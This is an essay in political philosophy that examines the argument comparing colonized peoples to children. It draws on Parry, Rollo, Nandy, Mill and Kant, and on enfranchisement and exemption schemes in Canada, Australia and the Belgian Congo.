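Defenders of empire often point to its benefits, such as railways or courts. *On Relational Injustice*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, argues that colonialism would have been wrong even if it had left the colonized better off overall. One of its examples is a burglar who wakes a sleeping householder and steals $1,000. Being woken saves the householder from dying when a faulty microwave explodes, but the burglar has still wronged him. The article argues that accidental benefits are not compensation, and that material gains in any case cannot make up for treating someone as an inferior. The burglar example fits a railway that a colonial government built to carry troops or export crops, but not the ruler described by the childhood analogy, who sincerely set out to help.

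In *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, the philosopher Jonathan Parry (2024) gives an account of paternalism that covers even sincere helpers. A person has the right to decide who may use her body or her property, so a neighbour may not take her car without permission even if he would put it to excellent use. Parry argues that competent people have a similar right to control whether others may use their good to justify intervening. If someone rejects a beneficial intervention, others may no longer cite the benefit to justify what they do to her.

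A surgeon needs a justification for cutting a patient open, and ordinarily it is that the operation will make her healthier. If she refuses the operation, he can no longer appeal to her health, and if he operates anyway, he cuts her open without justification. This is so even though the operation still benefits her and she may later be glad of it. It explains why a greater benefit would not help the surgeon's case, which is hard to explain if one merely weighs the gain to her health against the loss of her freedom. Parry's rule excludes only appeals to the patient's own good, so if she had a dangerous infection, the safety of other people might still justify isolating her.

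Colonial rulers seldom gave people a chance to refuse. Parry's theory appears to cover such cases, since LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), a summary of the published paper, describes the wrong as benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will". His theory also does not require establishing a ruler's motives. Van Oosterum, in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, distinguishes it from the approach of David Enoch and Daniel Groll, who hold that certain facts about a person exclude her good as a motive for acting. On their view, a governor who cared only about revenue might escape the charge of paternalism. Parry's theory does not let him defend himself by citing benefits his subjects rejected, whether or not he cared about them. Van Oosterum rejects both approaches and prefers an explanation of paternalism that does not exclude anyone's good from consideration.

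Parry's right belongs to individuals and carries over only in part to a whole people. It applies most directly to what officials did to particular adults. When an official forces a man to work so that he will acquire the habit of industry, the man can refuse the lesson, and the official may not then cite that lesson as a justification. The man's right to refuse depends on his own competence, not on whether his society is just, so Valentini's doubt about precolonial societies does not affect it.

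Public benefits are a harder case. A government cannot provide courts for the villagers who want them and withhold them from everyone else, and if each villager could veto the courts, no state could have any. If the people as a whole has the veto, someone must exercise it for them, and a chief might use it to keep his slaves. Renzo's example of the married couple suggests a middle position, in which each member has an interest in deciding with the others which public benefits to accept. An outsider who imposes courts overrides that interest, even for members who wanted courts. But he may still protect people who have not refused his help, such as the chief's slaves. That would justify freeing them, and perhaps staying long enough to keep them free, but it would not justify governing everyone else for their own improvement.

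None of this would persuade a colonizer who held the nonautonomy assumption, because Parry's right belongs only to competent people. A parent may give a child medicine the child has refused, and the colonizer would say he was doing the same. This gives Agrawal and Buchanan's account some more support, because someone who denies that people are competent gives himself a reason to disregard every objection they make to his rule, including their objection to being called incompetent.

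### Whether imagined benign colonizers are useful

Stilz's France, Valentini's Sweden and Renzo's kind master are all hypothetical. In *The irrelevance of benevolence*, Chan and Bagg argue that political theorists should stop relying on such cases. Theorists introduce them because they worry that if self-government is valuable only for preventing abuses, a ruler who committed none would be acceptable. Chan and Bagg reply that the link between foreign rule and abuse has held reliably through history, so an argument based on it is not fragile. They think an argument based on individual autonomy is less secure than it looks, because not every culture shares that ideal, whereas concern about poverty and repression is much more widespread.

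Chan and Bagg also think that imagined examples of colonialism without violence do harm, because they draw attention away from what colonizers did and make a concession to people who deny it. They compare this to granting claims of natural racial inferiority to defend equality, which they say nobody should do. The examples also imply that many people resisted colonial rule for the wrong reasons, since they were fighting dispossession and hunger at least as much as foreign rule itself.

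Chan and Bagg are probably right about what should matter most in a case against actual empires. Valentini also suggests that the Swedish takeover may seem wrong only because people's intuitions come from real takeovers, which tend to be violent and predatory. If so, the example is poor evidence for a separate wrong. But some defenders of colonial rule also condemned its abuses. Stilz quotes a French critic of forced labour who wrote in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonization because he accepted that it was generally just. A list of abuses would not have changed his mind, since he already opposed them and expected reform to end them. To answer him, a critic has to show either that reform would fail or that even a reformed colony would wrong the people in it.

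## The view that the argument also misdescribes children

Most critics of the childhood analogy object that colonized adults are not like children. They accept the usual picture of childhood, in which a child is an unfinished person whom adults must bring to reason. A smaller group of writers rejects that picture too. They think Europeans could look down on other peoples as children only because they already looked down on children.

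### Rollo's thesis

The political theorist Toby Rollo makes the boldest version of this claim in *Feral children* (2016). He calls the denigration and subordination of children misopedy, a word formed like misogyny. He argues that Western writers since ancient Greece have defined the adult as a rational, political being and the child as the opposite, close to an animal and made fully human only by education and discipline. In his account, Europeans later applied the same idea to whole peoples. Children, he argues, were the only people whom Europeans felt obliged to help but who could make no political claims. Classing Indigenous peoples with children therefore allowed settlers to take their land and regard forced schooling as a duty.

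Rollo argues that the link between children and colonized peoples is a homology, not an analogy. A human hand and a whale's flipper are homologous because they share a bone structure and an evolutionary origin, although they look different. An analogy, as he uses the word, is only a resemblance, which may be a coincidence. Comparing a civilization to a child, unlike comparing it to a growing plant, implies a duty to discipline it, because Europeans believed that children and "savages" matured by the same process, education in faith or, later, in reason. Rollo concludes that defenders of European empire had to depict Indigenous peoples as children.

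The distinction affects how a critic should reply. If the comparison is only an analogy, a critic can answer it by pointing out that colonized adults are not children. But if Rollo is right, that reply still lets governments rank people by maturity. He thinks this still happens in countries such as Canada, where Indigenous communities have to show literacy and marketable skills before the state takes their consent seriously. Communities with less schooling then count as less civilized, which gives the state an excuse to intervene in them.

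### The evidence from Greece, Schiller and Parkman

The Greek word *pais* meant both child and slave. Rollo takes this to show that Greeks thought servitude was natural for anyone who lacked reason. Greeks also mocked foreign speech as babble, and he traces "baby", "babble" and "barbarian" to one root that imitates an infant's sounds. Ancient writers argued about whether slavery and the subjection of women were natural, but Rollo says there is no record of anyone questioning the subjection of children. He infers that misopedy was more basic to Greek political thought than either slavery or the subjection of women.

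This evidence is weaker than he suggests. A master who calls his slave "child" may only be comparing him to a child, and people can use the same nonsense syllables for infants and foreigners without deriving one idea from the other. The silence about children is also ambiguous, since Greeks may have held children in contempt or may only have noticed that young children cannot look after themselves.

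Rollo's modern examples are clearer. In a lecture of 1789, the German writer Friedrich Schiller described the societies that European sailors had found as being at various levels of development, like children of different ages around an adult. He thought they showed Europeans their own past, and he found the picture embarrassing. In the nineteenth century, the American historian Francis Parkman, writing about the Native leader Pontiac, wrote that "Barbarism is to civilization what childhood is to maturity". He thought all savages were prone to deceit, whatever their colour or descent, including the barbarous ancestors of his own people.

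Rollo uses both passages to argue that Europeans could despise a people as childish without a theory of race, since they believed they had once been childish themselves. The passages support him on this, although Parkman also wrote about the faults and virtues of "the Indian race". They are weaker evidence for a homology, because Schiller's sentence is a simile and Parkman's has the standard form of an analogy, "A is to B as C is to D".

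Some later writers fit the thesis better. Auguste Comte, the French founder of sociology, held that societies mature through theological, metaphysical and then scientific stages, and Rollo reports that Comte denied this was only a metaphor. Recapitulation theorists such as Hall went further and claimed that a single process of development had produced both the European child and the adult "savage". For them the link was a homology in nearly the biological sense, but Rollo does not show that it had been one for the previous two thousand years.

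### Enemies, infidels and trading partners

Many arguments for empire did not depend on comparing colonized peoples with children. Rollo quotes Vitoria's remarks on the Indians' lack of intelligence as Vitoria's own opinion, although Vitoria never endorsed the argument they belong to. He did endorse the argument from travel and trade, which treats the Indians as parties to a law that binds both sides, and nobody expects infants to be bound by such a law.

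Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who defended Spain's wars against the Indians in 1547, compared Spanish rule with the rule of adults over children, but also with the rule of men over women and of masters over natural slaves. The last comparison implies that the people ruled will never grow up. Weltman's cases include other motives that required no view about anyone's maturity.

Rollo partly answers this by distinguishing the barbarian, whom ancient empires conquered for glory and enslaved, from the "Indian", whom settlers meant to educate. He adds that colonizers could deny people's humanity by calling them vermin, which prepared the way for physical genocide, or by calling them immature, which allowed colonizers to destroy their culture and describe this as help. His thesis would be much more plausible if it covered only projects of education and assimilation. But he also says that the Greeks,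 in conquering and enslaving barbarians, treated them as they thought children should be treated. If enemies, slaves and pupils all count as children, it is hard to see what imperial argument could be evidence against his thesis.

### Nandy on the ideology of adulthood

The Indian political psychologist Ashis Nandy, in *Reconstructing Childhood* (1987), had already given a less sweeping account. He holds that modern societies regard the adult as the finished product and childhood as an imperfect stage on the way. He calls this belief the ideology of adulthood, and it applies the theory of progress to a single life. Adults who hold it approve of whatever matches their idea of a good child as childlike, and frown on the rest as childish.

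Nandy finds this belief in two very different imperialists. James Mill, the father of John Stuart Mill, saw Britain as an elder society guiding a young one to maturity. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and politician in southern Africa, wanted to treat "the native" as a child, deny him the vote and rule him by despotism. Nandy suspects that Rhodes was also afraid of children, because they have not yet accepted what adults consider normal. This is guesswork, since a wish to keep power is enough to explain why Rhodes wanted to deny other people the vote.

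His example from the English factories is more persuasive. During the Industrial Revolution, some writers claimed that children who worked more than twelve hours a day in the mills were learning thrift, honesty and discipline. Nandy thinks many of these writers sensed that the work also made the employers rich. Rollo suggests that contempt for children may have begun as an excuse for using their labour, though he admits that nobody can be certain. In many industries in nineteenth-century Britain, children made up as much as half of the workforce. The mill owners' defenders sounded much like defenders of forced labour in the colonies, and they were wrong even though the workers they were talking about really were children.

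The historian Lloyd deMause objected to nostalgia about earlier childhoods, arguing that adults have ill-treated children throughout history and that the modern world is, if anything, somewhat kinder. Nandy concedes much of this, noting that infanticide was common in both Europe and India until the mid-nineteenth century, but he replies that modern oppression is colder and more impersonal. That may be true, but a child is still better off living under it than being left to die in an earlier society.

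Nandy also discusses Mohandas Gandhi, who rejected the idea that Britain stood to India as an adult to a child. But Gandhi made his sons live according to his own idea of a good child, and the eldest spent his life rebelling against him. This suggests that a person can reject the colonial comparison completely and still hold a severe view of children, so the two ideas are less closely connected than Rollo's homology implies.

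Nandy proposes regarding childhood as something like a culture, vulnerable but valuable in itself. He thinks cultures similarly have a right to exist because of the alternatives they offer, whether or not anyone can raise them to a "higher" state. But he warns against glamorizing children, because the innocent child is an adult fantasy too.

### The same metaphor for disabled and mad people

Mills and LeFrançois (2018), in *Child as Metaphor*, point out that doctors and officials have also compared disabled people and people with psychiatric diagnoses to children. Staff in Canadian institutions for intellectually disabled people treated inmates of all ages as children and restricted their movement. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that a disease he named drapetomania made enslaved people run away. He held that slaves, like children, could not help loving a kind master,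 and he prescribed keeping them enslaved and treating them like children as the cure. Every slave who ran away was evidence against this theory, but Cartwright could count it as support because he had defined running away as a disease.

Mills and LeFrançois disagree with Rollo on one point. They observe that colonial writers often described colonized peoples as permanently childlike, but someone who can never develop is not much like a child. They think such writers were really relying on an idea of disability. Their account fits Kidd, who had given up on native self-government in the tropics, better than Rollo's does. The comparison with disability is also flawed, because an adult who cannot manage money may still know where he wants to live and with whom.

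The analogy draws its appeal from the bond between parents and children, but it also harmed real children. Canadian officials who regarded Indigenous adults as children had little reason to respect them as parents, and the state forcibly took large numbers of their children away to residential schools.

Allerton (2020), in *Childhood*, stresses that societies differ widely in how they understand childhood. Mills and LeFrançois give a possible example from Gabriel Sagard, a French missionary who lived among the Huron in 1623 and 1624 and complained that they thought their own children wiser than the French. Roland Chrisjohn, an Oneida psychologist, told Mills and LeFrançois that the Iroquois word for children implies only that someone has not been around as long as others. The Huron may therefore have meant no insult, only that the French knew little about living in the bush. This is a guess,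 because the Huron spoke a related language but did not belong to the Iroquois Confederacy. Still, Chrisjohn's definition shows that people can call children inexperienced without calling them inferior.

### Mill's exclusion of children

In *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty in a sentence he called "hardly necessary". The political philosopher Thom Brooks notes that theories of freedom regularly leave children out in this way. Stanley (2017), in *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy*, adds that scholars have often criticized Mill's exclusion of "barbarians" but paid little attention to his exclusion of children.

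Stanley argues that Mill cannot defend a sharp line between dependent children and autonomous adults. Mill wanted adults to choose their own way of life instead of following custom. But other people discipline and socialize adults throughout their childhood, which according to Stanley leaves them unable to reach the kind of autonomy Mill prescribes. Stanley prefers the idea of relational autonomy, which holds that people develop and exercise the power to govern themselves through relationships with others. On this view, nobody should flatly deny liberty to children or hold up complete independence as the ideal for adults.

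Mill recognized society's power over the young, writing in *On Liberty* that if society lets many of its members grow up as mere children, it has itself to blame. He could reply to Stanley that a good upbringing makes people autonomous enough, even if it also shapes what they want. That seems right, but if autonomy comes in degrees, older children already have some of it, and Mill's exclusion of everyone under age looks too simple. His plan for "backward" societies has a similar problem, since it begins by teaching obedience, which is an odd way to train people to think for themselves.

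### What children are owed

Young children still need adults to look after them. A two-year-old cannot cross a busy road safely, and letting her try would not be a way of respecting a different way of life. Rollo criticizes Western thought for treating children as deficient instead of as people with their own ways of dealing with the world, but he does not say what adults should do when those ways would get a child killed.

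Rollo conflates the claim that children cannot yet do certain things, which is true, with the claim that they are therefore less than fully human, which does not follow. He cites a lecture by Vitoria as an example of misopedy, but Vitoria kept the two claims apart in that lecture, saying that even a boy who cannot yet reason exists for his own sake.

If childhood is a difference in this sense, parents keep their authority but have to justify more of what they do with it. A girl's poor judgement of traffic justifies holding her hand at the kerb, but not ignoring her when she says she is unhappy at school. Her parents should listen to her even when they will make the decision, and should give her a larger share in decisions as she becomes able to take it. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) similarly requires states to give a child's views weight according to the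 child's age and maturity. Mills and LeFrançois distrust the convention because they think it helps outsiders impose a Western model of childhood on other societies. That is a reason to be careful about who enforces it, but adults should still listen to children.

By this standard, colonial tutelage was bad guardianship even if its defenders were right that colonized peoples were like children, because their rulers would still have had to listen to them from the start and give them more say over time. Rhodes offered no vote at all. Rollo recounts that in 1885 the Canadian politician J. F. Lister opposed a bill to enfranchise Indigenous people on the grounds that they were "infants in the eye of the law". Many parents ask a twelve-year-old's advice about moving house, but even Mill's ideal despot waits until the last stage to ask the people's representatives for theirs.

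A defender of empire could object that nineteenth-century parents seldom consulted their children either, so colonial rulers met the standard of their time. Some rulers may have met it, but the defender claims that ruling a people is justified in the same way as bringing up a child, so if he expected too little of parents, he also expected too little of rulers. He would do better to promise that the guardian will consult the ward from the beginning. A better understanding of childhood does not refute this gentler version, but its defender would still have to show that a country full of farmers, judges and parents is immature.

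## Whether immaturity can belong to a whole people

The second premise of the childhood analogy is that the people to be ruled lacks competence. This could mean that all or nearly all of its adult members lack it, or that the average member does. It could also mean that the society lacks the institutions it needs to govern itself, such as courts that people obey, however competent its individual members are. Mill at least said he was talking about states of society. Many other writers moved between these claims without noticing.

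A small child's lack of judgement is no reason to overrule an adult who has sound judgement. The comparison with children can therefore justify governing a people as wards only if all its adults lack judgement, or so many that the exceptions are hardly worth looking for. That is roughly true of four-year-olds, but no defender of empire came close to showing it about the adults of any people.

Claims about averages are easier to support, at least for particular skills. In the nineteenth century, for example, a much larger share of adults could read in England than in Bengal. The claim about institutions can also be true, since countries in every part of the world have at times collapsed into civil war.

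### An invented test

Suppose there were a fair test of competence, and anyone who scored at least 70 points was competent. In one people, adults' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 15. The pass mark is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so about 91 percent of these adults pass. In a neighbouring people with a mean of 100 and the same standard deviation, the pass mark is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 98 percent pass.

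The difference in averages is real, and the failure rate is about four times as high in the first people. But if the neighbours rule the first people as wards, they treat all of its adults as incompetent, though nine in ten are competent. Many wards would be more competent than their guardians. If one adult is picked at random from each people, the one from the ruled people scores higher nearly a third of the time.

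Ruling the whole group would make sense only if the gap were enormous. If the mean were 70, the policy would still be wrong about the half of adults who passed. The mean would have to be about 45 for the policy to be wrong about no more than one adult in twenty.

The age of majority also misclassifies people, as a defender could point out, but only until a birthday, while a rule based on descent can misclassify them for life. Appointing guardians for particular people is also a better way to protect those who fail. The neighbours' courts do this for the 2 percent of their adults who are incompetent, rather than putting the whole country under guardianship, and courts could do the same for 9 percent.

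### Self-government as a collective capacity

A defender's best reply is to give up the claim about individuals. People govern a country together, and a group may be unable to do this even if each member runs his own life well. Eleven good footballers who have never met will probably lose to a trained team. Similarly, skilful farmers may have no court that two feuding clans would both obey, and no army that takes orders from civilians. On this view, it hardly matters that 91 percent would pass a test of individual competence.

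This is a serious point, but it leaves little of the comparison with a child. A child needs someone to decide for her because she cannot yet decide for herself. A society without courts contains thousands of adults who can say what they want from a court and judge whether a proposed one is fair. They lack shared rules and the confidence that others will keep to them. A neighbouring state can help by lending judges, training clerks or guaranteeing a truce between the clans, and the people concerned are competent to accept or refuse the help.

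The defender may answer that feuding clans will never agree on whose help to accept, so an outsider has to impose order first. That may sometimes be true, and the outsider may then stop the killing and keep the peace while the clans negotiate, in Europe as much as anywhere else. But a guardian also claims authority over matters such as how his wards use their property and bring up their children, and a feud gives no outsider that authority.

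Schapiro compares a child with people who have no common authority, and a defender of colonial rule might reverse the comparison to argue that a disunited people is like a child. Kant, whose political philosophy gave Schapiro the comparison, considered in *The Metaphysics of Morals* whether Europeans might found colonies by force to bring such peoples under law, and he rejected the argument as a cover for injustice. A disunited people does resemble a child in having no settled authority, but its members can already reason, so they can create one by agreement.

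### Whether a people can have a mind that matures

People often talk about what a nation wants or believes, which suggests that a nation has a mind and might therefore have an immature one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine when a group has something like a mind in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue its goals. A company or a government can meet this standard, but a crowd waiting for a train does not.

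List and Pettit show that such a group cannot always adopt the majority view on every question. Suppose three councillors agree that their town should build a dam if, and only if, it needs one and can afford one. Ana thinks the town needs the dam and can afford it. Ben thinks the town needs it but cannot afford it. Carla thinks the town can afford it but does not need it. Most of the councillors think the town needs the dam, and most think it can afford the dam, but only Ana wants to build it. If the council follows the majority on every question, it contradicts itself, although each councillor is consistent.

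The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent judgements if it has to accept any combination of consistent opinions, give every member equal weight and treat every question alike. A group has to relax one of these conditions. The council could, for example, vote only on need and cost, and derive its decision about the dam from the results.

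This result gives the defender some support, because it shows that a group can be incoherent when its members are not. A group can also mature in a way, as a council does when it starts to keep minutes, respect precedents and reopen conflicting decisions. But the councillors could adopt these procedures in an afternoon, without first becoming more mature themselves.

The theory also makes it hard to call a whole people immature. If a people is organized enough to form judgements and act on them, it already has a government of some kind. If it is not, it has no common mind, and an outsider can only govern its members. The comparison with a child works best for a people between these two cases, whose institutions are just taking shape. In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit suggests that outsiders can help such groups develop by holding them responsible before they are quite ready,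 as parents do with teenagers. Colonial tutelage did nearly the opposite by postponing responsibility. A guardian would also be running the lives of the group's members, who are not like children even if the half-formed group is.

Colonial governments sometimes dismantled the institutions a people already had. *The Indian Act*, a chapter in the 1996 report of Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, describes one case. In 1869 Parliament allowed officials to replace the governments of Native nations with elected councils. These councils dealt with matters such as roads, fences and stray cattle. They could not enforce their own rules, which also needed the federal cabinet's approval. The law was meant to undermine government at the level of the nation. Most communities did not want the new system, and the official in charge concluded that "the Indian mind is in general slow to accept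 improvements". If Native nations later seemed to lack working institutions, this policy was part of the reason.

### Enfranchisement in Canada

Several governments that treated a people as wards also let individual members apply to leave that status. In doing so, they conceded that some members were competent, and they had to choose tests to identify them. Those tests are better evidence of what the governments meant by immaturity than their speeches are.

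In 1857 the legislature of the Province of Canada, which covered parts of what are now Ontario and Quebec, passed *An Act to encourage the gradual Civilization of the Indian Tribes*. The Act let Native men apply for enfranchisement, which would release them from the laws that applied only to Indians. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, people often confuse enfranchisement with the right to vote, which was only one of its supposed advantages.

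A man over twenty-one could apply for enfranchisement to a panel of examiners that included the local missionary. He had to speak, read and write English or French well, have an elementary education and a good moral character, and owe no money. A man under forty who could not read had to speak one of the two languages, be sober, industrious and free of debt, and be "sufficiently intelligent to be capable of managing his own affairs". If he then satisfied the examiners for three years, the governor could enfranchise him.

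The phrase about managing his own affairs is a good definition of competence, and the Act would have needed no other requirement if competence had been the criterion. Knowing the settlers' language might protect a man from being cheated, so that requirement has some bearing on competence. But plenty of white farmers were in debt, and the province did not make them wards for it.

A man who passed did not get an ordinary adult's rights. He received up to fifty acres of his tribe's reserve and a lump sum in place of his share of its income. He could leave the land to his descendants but not sell it. If he died while his children were under age, the superintendent general of Indian affairs became the guardian of their property, even if their mother was alive. She could stay on the land only as long as the superintendent general thought she lived respectably.

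Only one man, Elias Hill, gained enfranchisement between 1857 and 1876. According to the Royal Commission, 102 people had gained it by 1918 and another 258 by 1920, a total of 360 in sixty-three years. The late rise came after Parliament opened enfranchisement to people who lived off the reserves, so it reflects that change more than any growth in competence.

Hardly anyone wanted to pass, so these numbers do not measure how many people could have. Native communities petitioned for the Act's repeal, refused to fund schools meant to assimilate their children, and would not let surveyors measure out the fifty-acre plots. An enfranchised man lost his say in the tribe's affairs, and his wife and children lost their membership with him, whether they agreed or not. Wardship also had some benefits, since reserve land was exempt from taxes and from seizure for debt. When the British government handed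 responsibility for Native peoples to the province in 1860, some of them replied that there was "sufficient intelligence in our midst to manage our own affairs". They wanted to be free of their guardian without leaving their nation, but the law offered no way to do this.

Parliament also made enfranchisement compulsory for some people. From 1876 to 1880, anyone classed as an Indian who earned a university degree or became a doctor, lawyer or clergyman lost that status automatically. A later law, in force from 1920 to 1922 and again from 1933 to 1951, let the government enfranchise anyone a board of examiners found fit. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official for Indian affairs, threatened to use it against Fred Loft, a Mohawk veteran of the First World War who led a national organization of Native people, to destroy his credibility with the people he spoke for. Compulsory enfranchisement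 differed from parents making a grown son leave home, because he remains their son, while an enfranchised person was no longer legally an Indian.

For women, the rules had even less to do with competence. From 1869, a Native woman who married a man without Indian status lost her own, though her choice of husband didn't show how well she could manage her affairs. When the minister David Laird introduced the Indian Act of 1876, he told Parliament that Indians must "either be treated as minors or as white men", which left no way for a Mohawk to be treated as an adult and remain a Mohawk.

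### Exemption certificates in Australia

Australian states controlled where Aboriginal people lived and worked, and issued certificates that exempted individuals from these controls. Under Western Australia's 1905 law, which set no test for exemption, a minister could exempt anyone he thought should not be subject to the law, and could revoke the certificate at any time.

*Exemption and Nyungar Letters in the West Australian Archives* (Haebich, Kickett and Colbung, 2023) describes a project that recovered more than 180 letters by Nyungar people, the Aboriginal people of the state's south-west. Most of the letters asked for exemption. Officials routinely refused, regardless of how the applicant lived, because they were preoccupied with the idea that Aboriginal people could not be trusted with alcohol. The local policeman was often also the official "protector" of Aboriginal people. The letters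 do not give an overall rate of refusal, but they show that many people wrote that they could run their own lives, and that officials were not judging them on their conduct.

New South Wales introduced certificates in 1943. Find & Connect's *Aborigines Welfare Board, State Government of New South Wales* lists what a holder gained, including the right to leave the state, drink alcohol and draw an old-age pension, which the government denied to people living on reserves. Some parents applied hoping a certificate would stop the state from taking their children. But holders could not enter a reserve, even to visit relatives, and they could lose the certificate for being drunk or for arguing with a representative of the Board. They had to show it to the police, and Aboriginal people called the certificates "dog tags".

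A competent adult may argue with an official, and usually has a reason to. A rule that takes away his freedom for arguing tests obedience, so a person who judged for himself was more likely to fail. The ban on visiting is just as hard to explain, because seeing his family does not make a man less able to handle money. AustLit recounts that Ella Simon, who received a certificate in 1957, legally became a non-Aboriginal person and could no longer associate with her own family. Queensland's 1939 law imposed similar terms. According to Cherbourg Memory's *Application for Exemption to the Act March 20 1949*, applicants there had to adopt a white way of life and stay away from other Aboriginal people.

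Ancestry also mattered. *Strategies of Elimination* (Ellinghaus, 2007) compares the New South Wales board with a board the United States sent to Oklahoma in 1917 to decide which Cheyenne and Arapaho were "competent" to own land outright. Both boards were more likely to release people with white ancestors. Such people may also have had more schooling or better English, which could explain part of the difference. But Ellinghaus points to other motives, since each exemption in New South Wales reduced the number of people the state had to support, and each finding of competence in Oklahoma put land on the market that white buyers wanted. She cites an estimate that Native Americans lost 23 million acres after officials released the owners from guardianship in this way.

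### Registration in the Belgian Congo

In the Belgian Congo, officials called Congolese with a mission education or skilled work *évolués*, French for "evolved people". From 1948 an évolué could apply for a card of civic merit, which exempted him from flogging and let him take legal disputes to a European judge. From 1952 he could apply for registration, which was harder to get and gave his whole family the same civil rights as Europeans. Neither status brought political rights, because no one in the colony had any.

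Tödt (2025), in *Colonial Masters of Ceremony*, describes how committees dominated by Europeans chose among the applicants. Members arrived at an applicant's home without warning, inspected all of it, and asked the neighbours whether he was having an affair. They could reject him if he had too little furniture, or if his family did not eat together at a table with knives and forks. Tödt thinks most Europeans in the colony would have failed. This is plausible, but the committees never examined any Europeans.

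One successful applicant was a medical assistant, whom Tödt calls Patrice S., who had served as a nurse in Burma during the Second World War. Two weeks after the committee approved him, an anonymous letter accused him of being slightly drunk and out after curfew on New Year's Eve. Officials held back his card while they investigated. They eventually cleared him, and he received it in July 1952. Neither the accusation nor the investigation concerned his ability to manage his life or care for his patients.

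By the late 1950s, 1,557 people had received the card and 217 had registered. Including their wives and children, they numbered 2,325, barely 2 percent of the évolués. Eutopia Legal History (2024) puts the colony's population in 1957 at 13 million, so about one person in 5,600 had either status. Tödt argues that the numbers stayed low because Belgian rule rested on the idea that Africans were less civilized than Europeans, and large numbers of legally equal Congolese would have undermined it. This is a better explanation than that the committees were measuring competence, which would mean that almost everyone else in the Congo lacked it, including most of the clerks, teachers and medical assistants on whom the colony depended.

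### What the tests measured

A defender could fairly compare these schemes to naturalization. Many countries require foreigners who apply for citizenship to speak the language and have a clean record, without implying that those who fail are children. The Royal Commission remarks that a Native man could in effect emigrate to Canada without leaving his own country. But a country does not make foreigners its wards because they have not applied for citizenship. If the examiners were checking whether people had adopted European ways, then those who failed or never applied had simply not adopted them, and their governments had no evidence that they needed guardians.

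The schemes do not fit the claim about institutions either. A government that believed a people lacked the institutions to rule itself would want that people's educated and solvent members to help run them. But Canada required such men to give up their say in the tribe's affairs once they qualified, and New South Wales barred them from its reserves.

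## When guardianship over a people is supposed to end

Officials in Canada, Australia and the Congo judged applicants one at a time to decide whether they had outgrown guardianship. The fourth premise of the childhood analogy is about a whole people: foreign rule will bring them to maturity and then end. A father doesn't decide when his child comes of age, because the law sets the age. There is no such age for a people, so someone has to judge when they are ready, and under colonial rule it was nearly always the ruler who did.

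Mill's test, whether discussion can improve a people, doesn't settle when guardianship should end, because somebody still has to apply it. In any given year a ruler can say "not yet" without breaking his promise to leave, but that answer becomes harder to defend as time passes. After sixty years of foreign rule, nearly every adult has grown up under it. If they still cannot govern themselves, the guardian has either taught them badly or was wrong to think that his rule would mature them. He may even have caused the incapacity, as the Supreme Court admitted about the tribes in *Kagama*. His failure to prepare them for self-government does not give him the right to keep ruling them.

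### A model of when guardians leave

Suppose a guardian gains *b* from each further year of rule, through trade, taxes, military bases or prestige, and loses *c* through spending on troops and administration and damage to its reputation. A guardian that considers only its own advantage leaves only when *c* exceeds *b*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 6, it stays, even if the ward matured a century ago. It leaves if a revolt doubles *c* to 12, whether or not the ward is ready.

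The ward's competence can make the guardian leave sooner only if it raises *c*, what the guardian loses by ruling, relative to *b*, what it gains. Competence often raises *c*, since people with newspapers and trade unions can organize strikes and embarrass their rulers abroad. But trained clerks and mechanics also make a colony more profitable. If training adds 3 to *b* and only 2 to *c*, the guardian has more reason to stay. If the guardian expects training to add more to *c* than to *b*, it has a reason not to train anyone.

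A guardian may keep some benefits after it leaves, such as a mining concession or an air base. If ruling is worth *b* a year to the guardian and the benefits it would keep are worth *r* a year, it gains only *b* − *r* a year by staying. A people willing to sign such terms may therefore become independent sooner than a people that is more capable of governing itself but refuses them.

Under real governments, companies may collect most of *b* while taxpayers bear most of *c*. Some rulers also have a conscience, and Mill's ruler, who works toward his own removal, would be reluctant to stay longer than necessary. The model can include that reluctance, but it then depends on the ruler's own opinion of his subjects, which his interests are likely to bias.

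Cambridge University Press' *Colonial origins of democracy and dictatorship* (2024), a post about a book by the political scientists Alexander Lee and Jack Paine, describes incentives of this kind. Officials in some imperial capitals feared that elections in the colonies would increase the pressure for autonomy and set a precedent for opposition groups at home. Where white settlers were numerous, they were relatively successful in demanding representation because they had stronger lobbies, could cripple a colony's economy by refusing to participate, and sometimes threatened revolt. Settlers often already knew how elections worked, as a defender of tutelage might reply, but that knowledge would not have given them a lobby in the capital.

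An outside body that certifies when a people is ready to govern itself could give the guardian a reason to leave by penalizing it for staying past that point. The body would need its own information about the people, and the people would need a way to ask it for a ruling. The body might also have to penalize a guardian for leaving too soon, since a guardian whose costs suddenly rise may abandon a people it has made dependent on it.

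### Whether people can learn freedom without having it

Certifying a people as ready for freedom assumes that it can become ready before it is free. Kant doubted this in a note in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He objected to "clever men" who said that a people struggling for civil freedom, or a landowner's serfs, were not yet ripe for freedom. He argued that our reason ripens only through our own efforts, which we can make only when we are free, so freedom will never come if it has to wait until people are ripe.

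Kant conceded that first attempts at freedom are crude, and usually more painful and dangerous than life under other people's orders and care. He did not protest if rulers, constrained by the circumstances of the time, postponed freedom "far, very far, into the future". But he rejected the principle that people once in bonds are essentially unfit for freedom and that rulers may therefore keep moving them further from it. A colonial governor could exploit Kant's acceptance of delay by pleading circumstances every year, but he would have to name those circumstances and could not cite his subjects' character as a reason.

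In *Milton* (1825), Macaulay defended the English Parliament's revolt against Charles I by arguing that the only cure for the evils of new freedom was freedom. He compared newly freed peoples to soldiers from a northern country who camp in a wine region. They get drunk at first, but after some months of plenty they drink less than they did at home. Politicians who said that no people should be free until it was fit to use its freedom reminded him of the fool who "resolved not to go into the water till he had learnt to swim".

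Macaulay also explained why the first years of freedom look so bad. He held that the violence of a revolution is proportional to the people's ignorance, and that their ignorance is proportional to the oppression they have lived under. Disorder after liberation would then be evidence against the old government. He accepted that if a people could overthrow despotism without cruelty or folly, half the objections to despotism would disappear. He did not apply all this to India. He told Parliament in 1833 that Britain could not give Indians a free government, though he hoped that they would one day demand European institutions.

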